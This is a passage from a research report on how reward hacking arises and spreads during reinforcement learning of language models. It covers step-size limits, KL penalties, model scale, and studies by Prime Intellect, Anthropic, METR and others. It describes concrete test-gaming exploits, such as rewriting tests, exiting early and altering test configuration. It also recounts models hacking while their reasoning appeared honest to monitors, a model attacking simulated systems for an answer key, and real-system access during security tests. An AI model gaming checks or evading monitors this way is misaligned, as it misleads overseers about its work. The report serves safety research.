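A hard cap on the KL divergence of each update takes effect only when the policy is changing fast. Suppose group-normalised training would produce a quiet period of 74 updates, followed by a rise in exploitation over 29. A cap of 0.0001 nats per update would barely lengthen the quiet period, to about 76 updates, but would lengthen the rise to about 158 (own calculation), making it more gradual. TRPO's usual cap of 0.01 nats would not have this effect, because the rise only just reaches that limit at its fastest point. PPO's clipping does not enforce a hard cap, so it can't be relied on to slow the rise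 either.

### Fast rises in planted and seeded exploits

Prime Intellect's planted-keyword runs come closest to a direct record of how an exploit's frequency changes during training. The word "silver" appeared in almost no responses at first, then rose to about half of them over roughly 20 steps and stayed above half afterward. The rise was fast, but it was spread over too many updates to be a discontinuity.

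Ordinary compounding can produce such a ramp. If "silver" began in 0.1% of responses and reached half of them around step 60, the rise from 1% to half would take about 40 steps under natural gradient, 19 with group normalisation and 6 under plain policy gradient (own calculations). The company doesn't report how often the untrained model used "silver", so the close match with group normalisation may be a coincidence.

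The company also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within each group of responses. This variance was near zero at first, rose steeply as the word became more common, and fell back once nearly every response contained it. In every run where the model learned the hack, the variance peaked within two steps of "liftoff", the company's term for the point when the word appears in more than half of responses. The company describes liftoff as the moment when the gradient signal for the hidden reward is strongest.

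The peak in variance is weak evidence that the exploit appeared abruptly. An all-or-nothing reward of 1, earned with probability $p$, has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half, so the peak would fall near liftoff even if the rise took a thousand steps. The variance is also a poor early warning, because it is only 4% of its maximum when the word appears in 1% of responses (own calculation).

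A long period without visible hacking can also make it hard to predict when hacking will take off. In another of the company's experiments, adding an instruction not to write about metals brought liftoff forward from step 64 to step 41. The company suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely from the start. With group normalisation, an initial rate about 2.4 times as high would be enough to explain the change, for example 0.24% instead of 0.1% (own calculation). A batch of 128 responses is too small to distinguish those two rates. The gap may also be noise, since the company apparently ran each condition only once. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave a smaller gap in the same direction, with liftoff at step 53 instead of 66.

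*Countdown-Code* studies an exploit that takes more work than adding a word. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its answer and one with the test, so it can cheat by rewriting either. Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them without being asked to. After this, hack rates were near zero at the start of reinforcement learning, but several models learned the exploit within 100 steps, and two of those later peaked at 80–90%.

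The researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking took off earlier when the set contained more hacks. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the hacking rate ended near 80% for all three mixtures, as the growth laws predict if the examples only raise the starting rate. In two Qwen2.5 models, the rate levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the 5% mixture, but reached roughly 45–52% with the others. In those two models, the starting rate evidently affected more than the delay before hacking took off, at least within the length of the runs.

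The researchers smoothed these curves with a rolling average, which turns a jump into a slope, so the curves can't show how sharp the rise was from one update to the next. When cheating began, the true reward levelled off in some models and fell in others. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which reuses the environment with hacks in 10% of its example solutions, also reports that reinforcement learning on the proxy reward quickly produced the exploit.

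### Same kind of bonus, different speeds

The best evidence that some exploits become common faster than others during training comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on health questions and instruction following, with a second language model grading the answers. They deliberately biased the grader to add 0.5 to the score of any response with a particular feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a strict output format.

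The onset was calculated with twelve pairs of thresholds so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary choice. Each pair set a minimum gap between the biased and unbiased scores and a minimum share of high-scoring responses with the feature. If the exploit rises fast, all twelve pairs should give nearly the same onset.

| Task | Planted bias | Most common onset | Range over twelve threshold pairs | Width of range |
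|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 68–79 | 11 steps |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 steps |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 steps |
| Instructions | Strict format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 steps |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 steps |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 steps |

Self-praise on health questions appeared most abruptly. Nothing crossed the thresholds for 459 steps, and then this exploit crossed all of them within seven. The strict format spread far more gradually, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whereas every other exploit in the table became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset. Because the researchers counted the feature among high-scoring responses, which the bonus helps to select, its share among all responses probably rose later.

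The grader's bonus was all-or-nothing in every run, so the type of reward can't explain why the format spread so slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the format was harder to produce. When they explicitly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The growth laws don't cover this case, because they assume the model can already perform an exploit and only has to do it more often.

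Raising or lowering the bonus hardly changed how quickly the format became more frequent. The researchers take this as further evidence that difficulty determined the speed. Group normalisation could also produce this result, since it can cancel out the size of the reward gap.

How long a feature stayed quiet before taking off also depended on how closely it was associated with good answers. On both tasks, features that were more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps took off sooner, possibly because training on the real task reinforced them too. Self-praise was more common in bad responses and took off last. This is only a rough pattern, based on three features per task, but it means an exploit's starting rate isn't the only thing that determines how long it stays quiet.

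Two of the eight combinations of task and bias led to no hacking during training: blessings in instruction following, and the strict format on health questions. The researchers suspect that these features were so rare that the model needed more training to find them, but neither run continued long enough to test this.

### Hacking and wider misalignment

Whether hacking starts suddenly matters more if other bad behaviour starts with it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models at the AI company Anthropic in coding environments from the company's production training. They defined the onset of hacking as the point where more than 2% of episodes contained a hack. Around that point, the models also began to score worse on tests of misalignment (behaviour that goes against what developers and users want) in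 situations unrelated to the coding tasks.

A run crosses a threshold of 2% much earlier than Deng and colleagues' threshold of half. Under the group-normalised law, a run that starts at 0.16% and reaches half at step 100 passes 2% at about step 73 (own calculation). Two studies with identical curves could therefore report onsets about 27 steps apart.

The two measures rose together, which suggests that hacking and misalignment are linked but doesn't show that either rose abruptly. If misalignment increases smoothly with hacking, its curve will look as steep as the hacking curve.

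At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result with open models, Olmo and GPT-OSS, and found a less consistent link between reward hacking and misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they told the models about three ways to cheat the tests, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning them on about 70,000 synthetic documents. Most of the models learned to hack, but their misalignment varied greatly between evaluations. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned answers 65% of the time on one evaluation and at most 5.5% on three others.

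In two of the four models, fine-tuning on the documents raised misalignment scores before reinforcement learning began, so hacking can't account for all of the increase. Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment throughout training in only one run. In the others, they tested a single checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, so those runs can't show whether hacking and misalignment rose at the same time.

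In their experiments with a KL penalty towards the starting model, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often hacked the tests while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss such hacks, or could make their onset look late and sudden when the behaviour had been spreading for some time. Hacking can also reverse. In one of their runs, the model learned to hack and then stopped. Tampering also faded in Wu and Tang's runs, but it later returned.

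Before a model visibly hacks, it may already be learning things that a hack rate can't measure. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies what a model learns about the proxy reward during this period.

### Graded flaws rise from the first update

With Gao and colleagues' learned reward models, the true reward rose and then fell along a smooth curve, with no abrupt switch. The difference is probably due to whether the flaw rewards partial exploitation. A reward model that slightly favours longer or more confident answers gives a little extra credit for every small move in that direction, whereas a grader that accepts a fake test function gives no credit until the fake is complete.

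Natural gradient makes the contrast exact. After $t$ updates, it has multiplied the starting probability of every output by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta t r}$, where $r$ is that output's reward. Suppose first that a flaw is graded, and the reward it adds follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ across the starting model's responses. If nothing else affects the reward, then

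$$\text{average reward gained} = \eta\,t\,\sigma^2,$$

which is a straight line from the first update. If the flaw is instead all-or-nothing and worth $\Delta$, the odds of the exploit grow as $e^{\eta t \Delta}$. Halfway through the time it takes to go from 0.16% to 50%, the exploit has reached only 3.8% (own derivation). Over the same period, a graded flaw has made exactly half its total gain, because its rate of growth never changes. A graded flaw has no quiet stretch because nearly every response already has some of the feature, so there is always something to reinforce.

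Many all-or-nothing exploits can also produce a smooth curve when averaged together. The keywords in Prime Intellect's forest stories took off at different times, from step 11 for "forgotten" to past step 100 for "Tuesday", so their average would rise slowly across the whole run. The same applies to an average over problems or random seeds, if each one switches at a different time. A smooth average is therefore no evidence that individual exploits spread gradually. Prime Intellect tested only all-or-nothing hacks and lists graded ones as future work, so those runs provide no comparison of the two in the same environment.

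### Measurements that would settle the dispute

None of these studies shows a discontinuity, and most of the evidence fits a fast but continuous rise after a long period in which the exploit was too rare to measure. To confirm this, researchers would have to plot hack rates on a logarithmic scale for many seeds and several step sizes.

Plotting an exploit's frequency on a logarithmic scale would make its early growth visible, because a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 takes up as much space as a rise from 1% to 100%. The shape of the line would also help identify the growth law. While an exploit is rare, its doubling time stays constant under natural gradient. Under group normalisation with large groups, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, and under plain policy gradient each takes half as long as the one before. Group normalisation with small groups matches plain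 policy gradient while the exploit is very rare. A flat line followed by a vertical one would be inconsistent with all of these laws.

Varying the learning rate would test directly for a discontinuity. If growth is continuous, a run with half the learning rate should follow the same curve over twice as many updates, and each update during the rise should increase the hack rate by about half as much. If the largest increase from a single update stays the same no matter how low the learning rate is, the change is abrupt in the strict sense. If the learning rate decays during training, researchers should compare runs by the sum of the learning rates so far rather than by the number of updates.

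Deng and colleagues have collected much of the necessary data and plan to release it. Their 325 runs cover 33 training set-ups and three learning rates, with every rollout recorded at every step. Two of the learning rates differ by a factor of 2.3, which should shift onset by more than it usually varies between seeds. But the runs at the lower of those rates probably ended before onset, so someone would have to extend them.

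Training rollouts alone contain too few examples of the rarest exploits to show how they develop. At 256 rollouts per step, ten runs together would contain about four examples per step of an exploit at 0.16%, but only one every forty steps of an exploit at one in 100,000. Researchers could get more examples by sampling extra responses from saved checkpoints. Before training began, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems in their test-rewriting environment, about a million in total. A sample of that size would contain about ten examples of the one-in-100,000 exploit (own calculations). Repeating it at a few checkpoints in each run would show whether the exploit grew gradually or appeared abruptly.

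## Whether larger models and longer runs change the answer

The evidence for a fast but continuous rise comes from following one model through training. Researchers can also see a different kind of jump when they train models of several sizes and compare the finished policies. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls these jumps phase transitions. If they are common, a limit that prevented reward hacking in one model might fail on the next larger one, even if the developer had tested it thoroughly on the smaller model.

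### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues trained agents to direct cars on a highway, set pandemic restrictions in a model of Austin, Texas, dose insulin for a diabetes patient, and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, of which four gave some goal the wrong weight, four measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing on only part of the road. For each proxy, they varied the width and depth of the agent's neural network, which changed the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

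| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger models | Fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
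| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The best-known case is the blocked on-ramp described earlier, where the proxy rewards average speed. Small policies let the cars they control merge, which slows the other traffic slightly, while larger policies stop them on the ramp. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 travel at 25 metres per second. If they stop, the other 18 travel at 30 and the average across all 20 rises to 27. But over a three-kilometre trip, the average journey time rises from 120 seconds to 150 if the two stopped cars take ten minutes (own calculation with invented numbers). Stopping a car takes little skill, so the smaller networks may have been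 able to represent this exploit but did not learn it.

Some of the other cases look less like cheating. In the pandemic task, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Its true reward fell because Pan and colleagues also counted the political cost of restricting people who could see no emergency. In the glucose task, larger policies reduced the patient's health risk but spent more on insulin than they saved on hospital visits. That is a failure only if the goal was really to keep costs down.

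The sharp drops in true reward all appeared when Pan and colleagues compared models of different sizes. They varied the length of training only in Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued. The proxy's flaw appears to be the same one that did no harm when they compared model sizes, so longer training and a larger network are not interchangeable ways of adding optimisation.

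All four sharp drops came from the traffic and pandemic tasks, where Pan and colleagues trained with PPO. Clipping was therefore active every time, and the larger policies still ended up with the exploit. But the researchers never varied the clip range, so we can't tell whether a tighter one would have helped. They also took most settings from earlier software but not the learning rate, so step size may have differed between models. No step limit could have smoothed these drops, because it restricts the change from one update to the next within a run, and the drops are differences between policies from separate runs.

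Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough, and proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, usually a small one, and must judge whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. Their baseline detectors compared the two policies' action probabilities. Guessing would score 50%. Detectors that used the average distance between the probabilities scored up to 88.9% on a highway bottleneck, but no more than 55.4% on the merging task with the speed proxy. Using the range of distances over a rollout raised the best score on that merging task to 71.4%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

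These scores are discouraging for anchored limits, which restrain a similar average distance. If that distance barely separates policies that block the ramp from policies that don't, it would be hard to set a cap that excludes only the ones that block it. The merging test had just 23 policies, seven of them problematic, so the figures are rough.

### Why a limit might fail on a larger model

A larger model may use the exploit more often before training begins. The earlier hack with three independent choices appears once in a million attempts if a small model makes each choice with a probability of 1%, but once in a thousand if a larger model makes each with a probability of 10%. At a clip range of 0.2, the number of full-sized updates needed for the hack to appear in half of rollouts falls from about 72 to about 34. Under plain policy gradient, its onset comes about a thousand times sooner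 (own calculations). A modest improvement at each part of a complicated exploit can therefore remove more than half of the delay that a step limit provides.

An anchored limit loses more protection, because the starting hack rate also affects the final one. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, the final hack rate rises from 2.2% on the small model to 96% on the large one (own calculation). A developer who chose the penalty on the small model and kept the same settings for the large one would go from near-prevention to almost no protection.

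Larger models also tend to be better at the honest task, which can outweigh even a large rise in the initial hack rate. In the earlier model of competition between honest work and an exploit, an exploit that starts at 0.16% takes over if honest attempts succeed 20% of the time at first and improve by 0.4 percentage points per update. Suppose a larger model starts with ten times as much hacking, 1.6%, but solves half of the problems honestly. At the same pace of improvement, its hacking peaks at about 20% and then declines (own calculation).

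A small model may be incapable of some exploits. Any limit on update size will then appear to prevent them, so testing the small model won't show whether the limit works. This is a serious problem for developers who test training settings on small models to save money.

The idea that larger models change their behaviour more per nat of KL divergence is harder to defend. Whatever the model's size, the minimum divergence needed to move an exploit from one share of responses to another depends only on the two shares. Going from one in a million to half takes at least 6.2 nats, and going from one in a thousand to half takes at least 2.8 (own calculations). A larger model could get a bigger increase in the exploit per nat only if less of its divergence came from changes unrelated to the exploit.

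A fixed learning rate does not limit the size of updates equally at every model size. Adam moves each parameter by very roughly the learning rate at each update, so a model with 16 times as many parameters would move about four times as far in Euclidean distance at the same learning rate (own calculation). How much this changes the model's behaviour has to be measured.

### Evidence from language models

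Beigi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of model sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming problems, using the same reward and training budget for each. A program could cheat the tests by returning an object that compares equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or altering the test configuration. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests and less than 0.1 on a complete set.

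The final hack rate rose with model size, from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues also showed each model a set of fixed hacks and asked whether the code was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. The smallest model gave clear answers to all three questions for only 10% of the hacks, compared with 62% and 78% for the larger ones. This is consistent with the smallest model lacking some of the understanding these exploits require.

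Three model sizes are too few to establish the threshold-like pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe. Each doubling of size multiplied the odds of hacking by about 2.9 between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and by about 2.0 between 7 and 14 billion (own calculation). This looks more like a gradual increase that slows down than a threshold.

The smallest model might also have hacked more if it had trained for longer. Beigi and colleagues treat its scores as the level at convergence, but all the models had the same training budget, so the smallest got no extra time. Around the onset of hacking, the 14-billion-parameter model went from 25% hacking to roughly 40% in about 16 steps. If the smallest model was still climbing at the same rate in log-odds, it would have gone from 8% to 25% in about 31 more steps (own calculation). Extending its run would show whether size had changed the final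 hack rate or only when hacking began.

Other results are evidence against a simple effect of size. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same, although the larger policy started out better and gained less from training. The larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps, so if anything it needed more updates to become over-optimised. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may only be a better model of the human demonstrations it began from, which would not make it better at exploiting the reward model.

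They tested only two model sizes and warn that their laws may not hold once models can manipulate a reward deliberately. But their result shows that increasing model size alone does not necessarily make models exploit a graded flaw faster.

The planted-keyword runs gave a similar result for a simple all-or-nothing exploit. Prime Intellect's 3-billion-parameter model reached liftoff no sooner than its 1-billion-parameter model, with or without the added instruction about metals. These are single runs over a narrow range of sizes, but the larger model had no advantage in skill here because almost any model can write the word "silver".

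EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, requires more skill to hack. It has about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. Some exploits need only a particular string in a comment, while others require the program to alter the inputs from which the grader computes the correct answers. A model can deduce each flaw from hints in the problem description. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models hardly learned to hack through reinforcement learning. In the published example run, the gap between the flawed and the secure grader grew about five times more slowly than the reward did, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that passed a weak test. The models hacked readily only when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

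EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen3 used fewer than 5%. A model's family can evidently matter more than its size, at least within this range. In *Countdown-Code*, too, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did not.

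These results suggest that model size matters when the exploit is hard. A larger model gains little on a keyword or a graded flaw, because small models can already exploit those. It gains much more when the hack requires understanding how the grader works. A limit on update size can then fail on the larger model even if nothing unusual happens in training, because the model already uses the exploit more often when training starts.

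### More reinforcement learning

Frontier models also go through far more reinforcement learning than any of these experiments used, which gives rare exploits more chances to appear. With the same model and step limit, an exploit that occurs once in a billion rollouts has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten million rollouts and a 63% chance of appearing in a billion rollouts (own calculation).

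*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling that developers had trained further with this method. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Reinforcement learning does not add parameters, so size can't explain the difference. But two models are too few to show whether the exploit rate grew with the amount of training or came from some particular part of it. The survey draws no general conclusion about scale from differences between models, because their training, prompts and tasks also differ.

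Developers' accounts are first-hand but less controlled. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

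In the summer, the company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. The pause followed incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. It was mainly meant to add monitoring for escape attempts, so it is weaker evidence about reward hacking than the April freeze.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that Anthropic trained on 80 environments the company knew were hackable. The model learned to hack and went on to attack simulated outside systems to get an answer key. One of the researchers adds that hacking is very hard to eliminate in very large amounts of reinforcement learning, and will probably get harder to eliminate as models get smarter. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic likewise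 wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

These statements deserve weight, since few outsiders can see training at this scale. But no smaller model was trained on the same 80 environments for comparison. Anthropic also described the number of environments as the immediate problem that spring. Doubling the number of environments creates more loopholes to find, even if the models stay the same size.

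Cheating also makes models harder to evaluate. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

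METR did not believe that Sol was far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, so general ability alone probably doesn't explain its record rate of cheating. METR also says that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect the rate. Because METR tested a finished model, its results can't show when in training the cheating began or how large the updates were at the time. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says they did not change its conclusions.

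The 2026 reports show that exploits persist at the largest scale under whatever limits the developers used. They do not show whether tighter limits would have delayed the exploits or lowered the final hack rate, because no developer has published how the onset of hacking changes with step size for a frontier model.

### Separating size from everything else

A useful experiment would train several sizes of one model family on the same exploit, with several step limits at each size. Researchers would need to match the KL divergence per update, not just the learning rate, because the same learning rate can change two models by different amounts. They would also need to match the initial hack rates, for example by fine-tuning the smaller models on a few examples of the hack. If the hacking curves then coincided, size would have mattered only through the initial hack rate. If larger models still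 hacked sooner or settled at a higher hack rate, size would matter in some other way, such as through faster learning or a more reliable exploit.

The most informative experiment would compare how much a tighter limit delays reward hacking in models of different sizes. If halving the maximum update size doubles the time to onset in every model, developers could measure the delay on a small model and apply the same factor to a large one. If the factor shrinks as models grow, developers who tuned the limit on small models would overestimate how long it delays reward hacking in large ones.

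The simulator that Deng and colleagues built carried over from their smaller model to their larger one, which suggests that the dynamics are similar over that range. Their runs took about 13 GPU-hours each on the smaller model and 49 on the larger. Comparing two model sizes and three step limits, with ten seeds each, would take about 1,900 GPU-hours at the same run length, or about 9,400 if every run lasted five times as long (own calculations). Their whole collection took 9,000, so a comparison of this size is feasible. Extending it to frontier models would require developers to record hack rates and the KL divergence of each update during training, and to publish both.

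## What happens when limits are tightened or runs continue

Without such records from frontier models, the most direct evidence comes from small models and short runs. Several groups have tightened a limit or trained for longer and recorded what happened to an exploit. Most were testing something else, so their comparisons often change several things at once or end too early.

### A lower learning rate in the test-rewriting runs

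Deng and colleagues varied more limits than most studies did, testing three learning rates and KL penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01. They report that changing the learning rate alone could markedly change how hacking developed, but they don't report when hacking began at each KL weight. The only result in their tables that isolates a limit comes from the set-up with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, in which all ten runs probably ended before hacking began.

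The simulator's error for this set-up was exactly zero, so it too must have placed the onset of hacking at or beyond the end of training. The simulator treats a lower learning rate only as slower progress, so the delay view predicts the absence of hacking, as does the prevention view.

Measured by accumulated learning rate, the runs at lower rates covered only the early part of a default run. The rate rises for ten steps and then decays along a cosine curve. If it decays to zero over 193 steps, the average length of the larger model's runs, then a full run at $3\times10^{-5}$ accumulates as much learning rate as the first 47 steps at the default, and a full run at $1\times10^{-5}$ as much as the first 18 (own calculations). If hacking took over after about step 47 at the default rate, every run at $3\times10^{-5}$ would end without it even if the lower rate only delayed hacking.

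The simulator's update rule also limits what its accuracy can show. Let $u_t$ be how far training has shifted the log-odds of hacking on one problem, relative to ordinary failure. Leaving out a term that smooths successive updates, the rule is

$$u_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\,u_t + \eta_t b_t.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the scaled learning rate, $A_t$ amplifies or dampens the shift so far, and $b_t$ adds a push from the current batch. Both $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on which rollouts were correct or hacked, including rollouts on other problems. A parallel rule tracks correct solutions. If $A$ and $b$ were constant and $A$ negative, the shift would settle at $-b/A$, which does not depend on the learning rate (own derivation). The simulator can therefore represent a hack rate that levels off, but it cannot represent smaller steps making that rate level off lower. It also has no input for the KL weight.

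Excluding the set-up with zero error raises the simulator's average error from 11.3% to 12.9%, compared with 26.9% for predicting five of a set-up's real runs from the other five (own calculations). The simulator still predicts better, but only at the default learning rate.

At the default learning rate, other choices greatly changed when hacking began. The curricula that delayed hacking by 96.6% on average did so without a tighter limit on update size, and they produced 4.7% more correct solutions before hacking began, in relative terms, than the standard orderings. More rollouts can also make hacking start earlier, so any test of step size has to keep the order of problems and the number of rollouts fixed.

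### Half the learning rate without clipping

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also compared step limits in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, although they did not design the study for that purpose. They trained chat models against a learned reward model using PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older method that they ran without clipping and at half of PPO's learning rate. The true reward was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a second model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

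The table shows when the proxy reward and the win rate first came apart, for the three models that hacked under PPO.

| Model | PPO learning rate | First sign with PPO | A2C learning rate | First sign with A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | $6\times10^{-7}$ | about step 10,000 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | about step 15,000 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | $3\times10^{-7}$ | about step 1,500 | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ | by step 3,000 |
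| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | $2\times10^{-7}$ | about step 1,600 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | none by about step 4,200 |

If the learning rate only rescales time, halving it should double the time to onset. The observed factors are about 1.5 and up to 2 for the two Gemma models, and more than 2.6 for Llama (own comparison). The Gemma results look like delay, and both models later lost much of their win rate under A2C. The Llama run ended without onset, so it doesn't show whether reward hacking was delayed or prevented.

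In every model, hacking began later in the runs with the lower learning rate, even though removing the clipping might have been expected to make it begin earlier. PPO and A2C also differ in other ways, including how they reuse old batches and train the network that estimates expected reward. The onset times are approximate readings from single training curves, so they are only weak evidence that limiting update size delays hacking.

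The effect of learning rate also varied between models. Under PPO, Llama showed signs of hacking about six times sooner than the smaller Gemma model, even though its learning rate was a third as high.

### A stronger penalty and a second pass through the data

Fu and colleagues also varied the strength of an anchored limit. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for two passes through about 33,000 prompts and compared KL penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1. The stronger penalty lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Capping the proxy reward had a similar effect.

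This is the clearest evidence here that tightening a limit can improve the result without changing the reward model. It shows less over-optimisation over two epochs, but not permanent prevention. It also compares the two penalties after the same amount of training, when the policy under the weaker penalty had moved further from the start. The result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty gave no more true reward at a given distance from the start. If the weakly anchored policy had moved past the peak in true reward, one that stayed nearer the start could score better without exceeding that peak.

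The researchers' preferred remedy changes the reward and leaves the size of updates alone. They call it Preference as Reward (PAR), and it replaces the raw score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the starting model. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so further increases in an already high score earn almost nothing.

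After one epoch, three methods had largely avoided the collapse seen in plain PPO: PAR, averaging the weights of five reward models, and rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum. When all three were trained for a second epoch, win rates stayed comparatively high and stable under PAR but fell under the other two. A study that stopped after one epoch could have concluded that those two methods prevented the collapse, when they had only delayed it.

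PAR may also only delay reward hacking, which is how Fu and colleagues describe it. A response that matches the reference scores 0.5, and the maximum score is 1. With the KL weight of 0.005 used in these runs, the formula for the penalised optimum still lets the odds of a maximum-scoring response over one that matches the reference rise by a factor of about $10^{43}$ (own calculation). The bounded reward weakens the push towards extreme scores late in training, but the KL penalty is far too weak to stop it.

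Continued training does not always increase hacking, however. When Wong and colleagues extended runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, hack rates barely changed.

### Anchoring the model's default behaviour

A stronger suppression of hacking comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the same kind of test-rewriting environment as Deng and colleagues, for 200 updates with three random seeds. During training, a system prompt told the model that it was an expert programmer. Their method limits how much the model changes when it has no system prompt, which they take to reveal its default persona:

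$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}(R \mid \text{programmer prompt}) - w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{no prompt})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \text{no prompt})\right).$$

This is an anchored limit, but it measures distance in a different context from the one that earns the reward. The policy can still change its behaviour as a programmer, as long as the change does not spread to its default behaviour. The researchers compared this limit with an ordinary KL penalty in the training context, using a weight of 0.05 for both.

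The table gives results on 150 held-out problems, averaged for this report over four system prompts. Here a response counts as a hack only if its code is wrong but its own test function passes.

| Training method | Correct solutions | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Default-persona penalty | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

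Both penalties nearly eliminated hacking within 200 updates. The ordinary penalty also eliminated most of the improvement in honest work, a risk raised in the prevention argument, while the persona penalty kept it. The accuracy figures are less certain than the hack rates, because repeated GRPO runs varied by several percentage points. With weights from 0.01 to 1, the persona penalty held hacking to at most 0.7% under the ordinary prompts. At the lowest weight, a prompt that explicitly invited hacking still produced it 7.6% of the time, and higher weights mostly lowered accuracy.

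The ordinary penalty worked much better than the simple theory predicts. At a weight of 0.05 with group-normalised rewards, the two-action model predicts that the penalty will not lastingly restrain any exploit whose initial probability is above about one in $10^{17}$ (own derivation). Either the exploit was still becoming more frequent, or the model leaves out something important. For example, it omits that the penalty restrains every part of the response, and so may suppress changes that make test-rewriting more likely before the exploit itself earns any reward.

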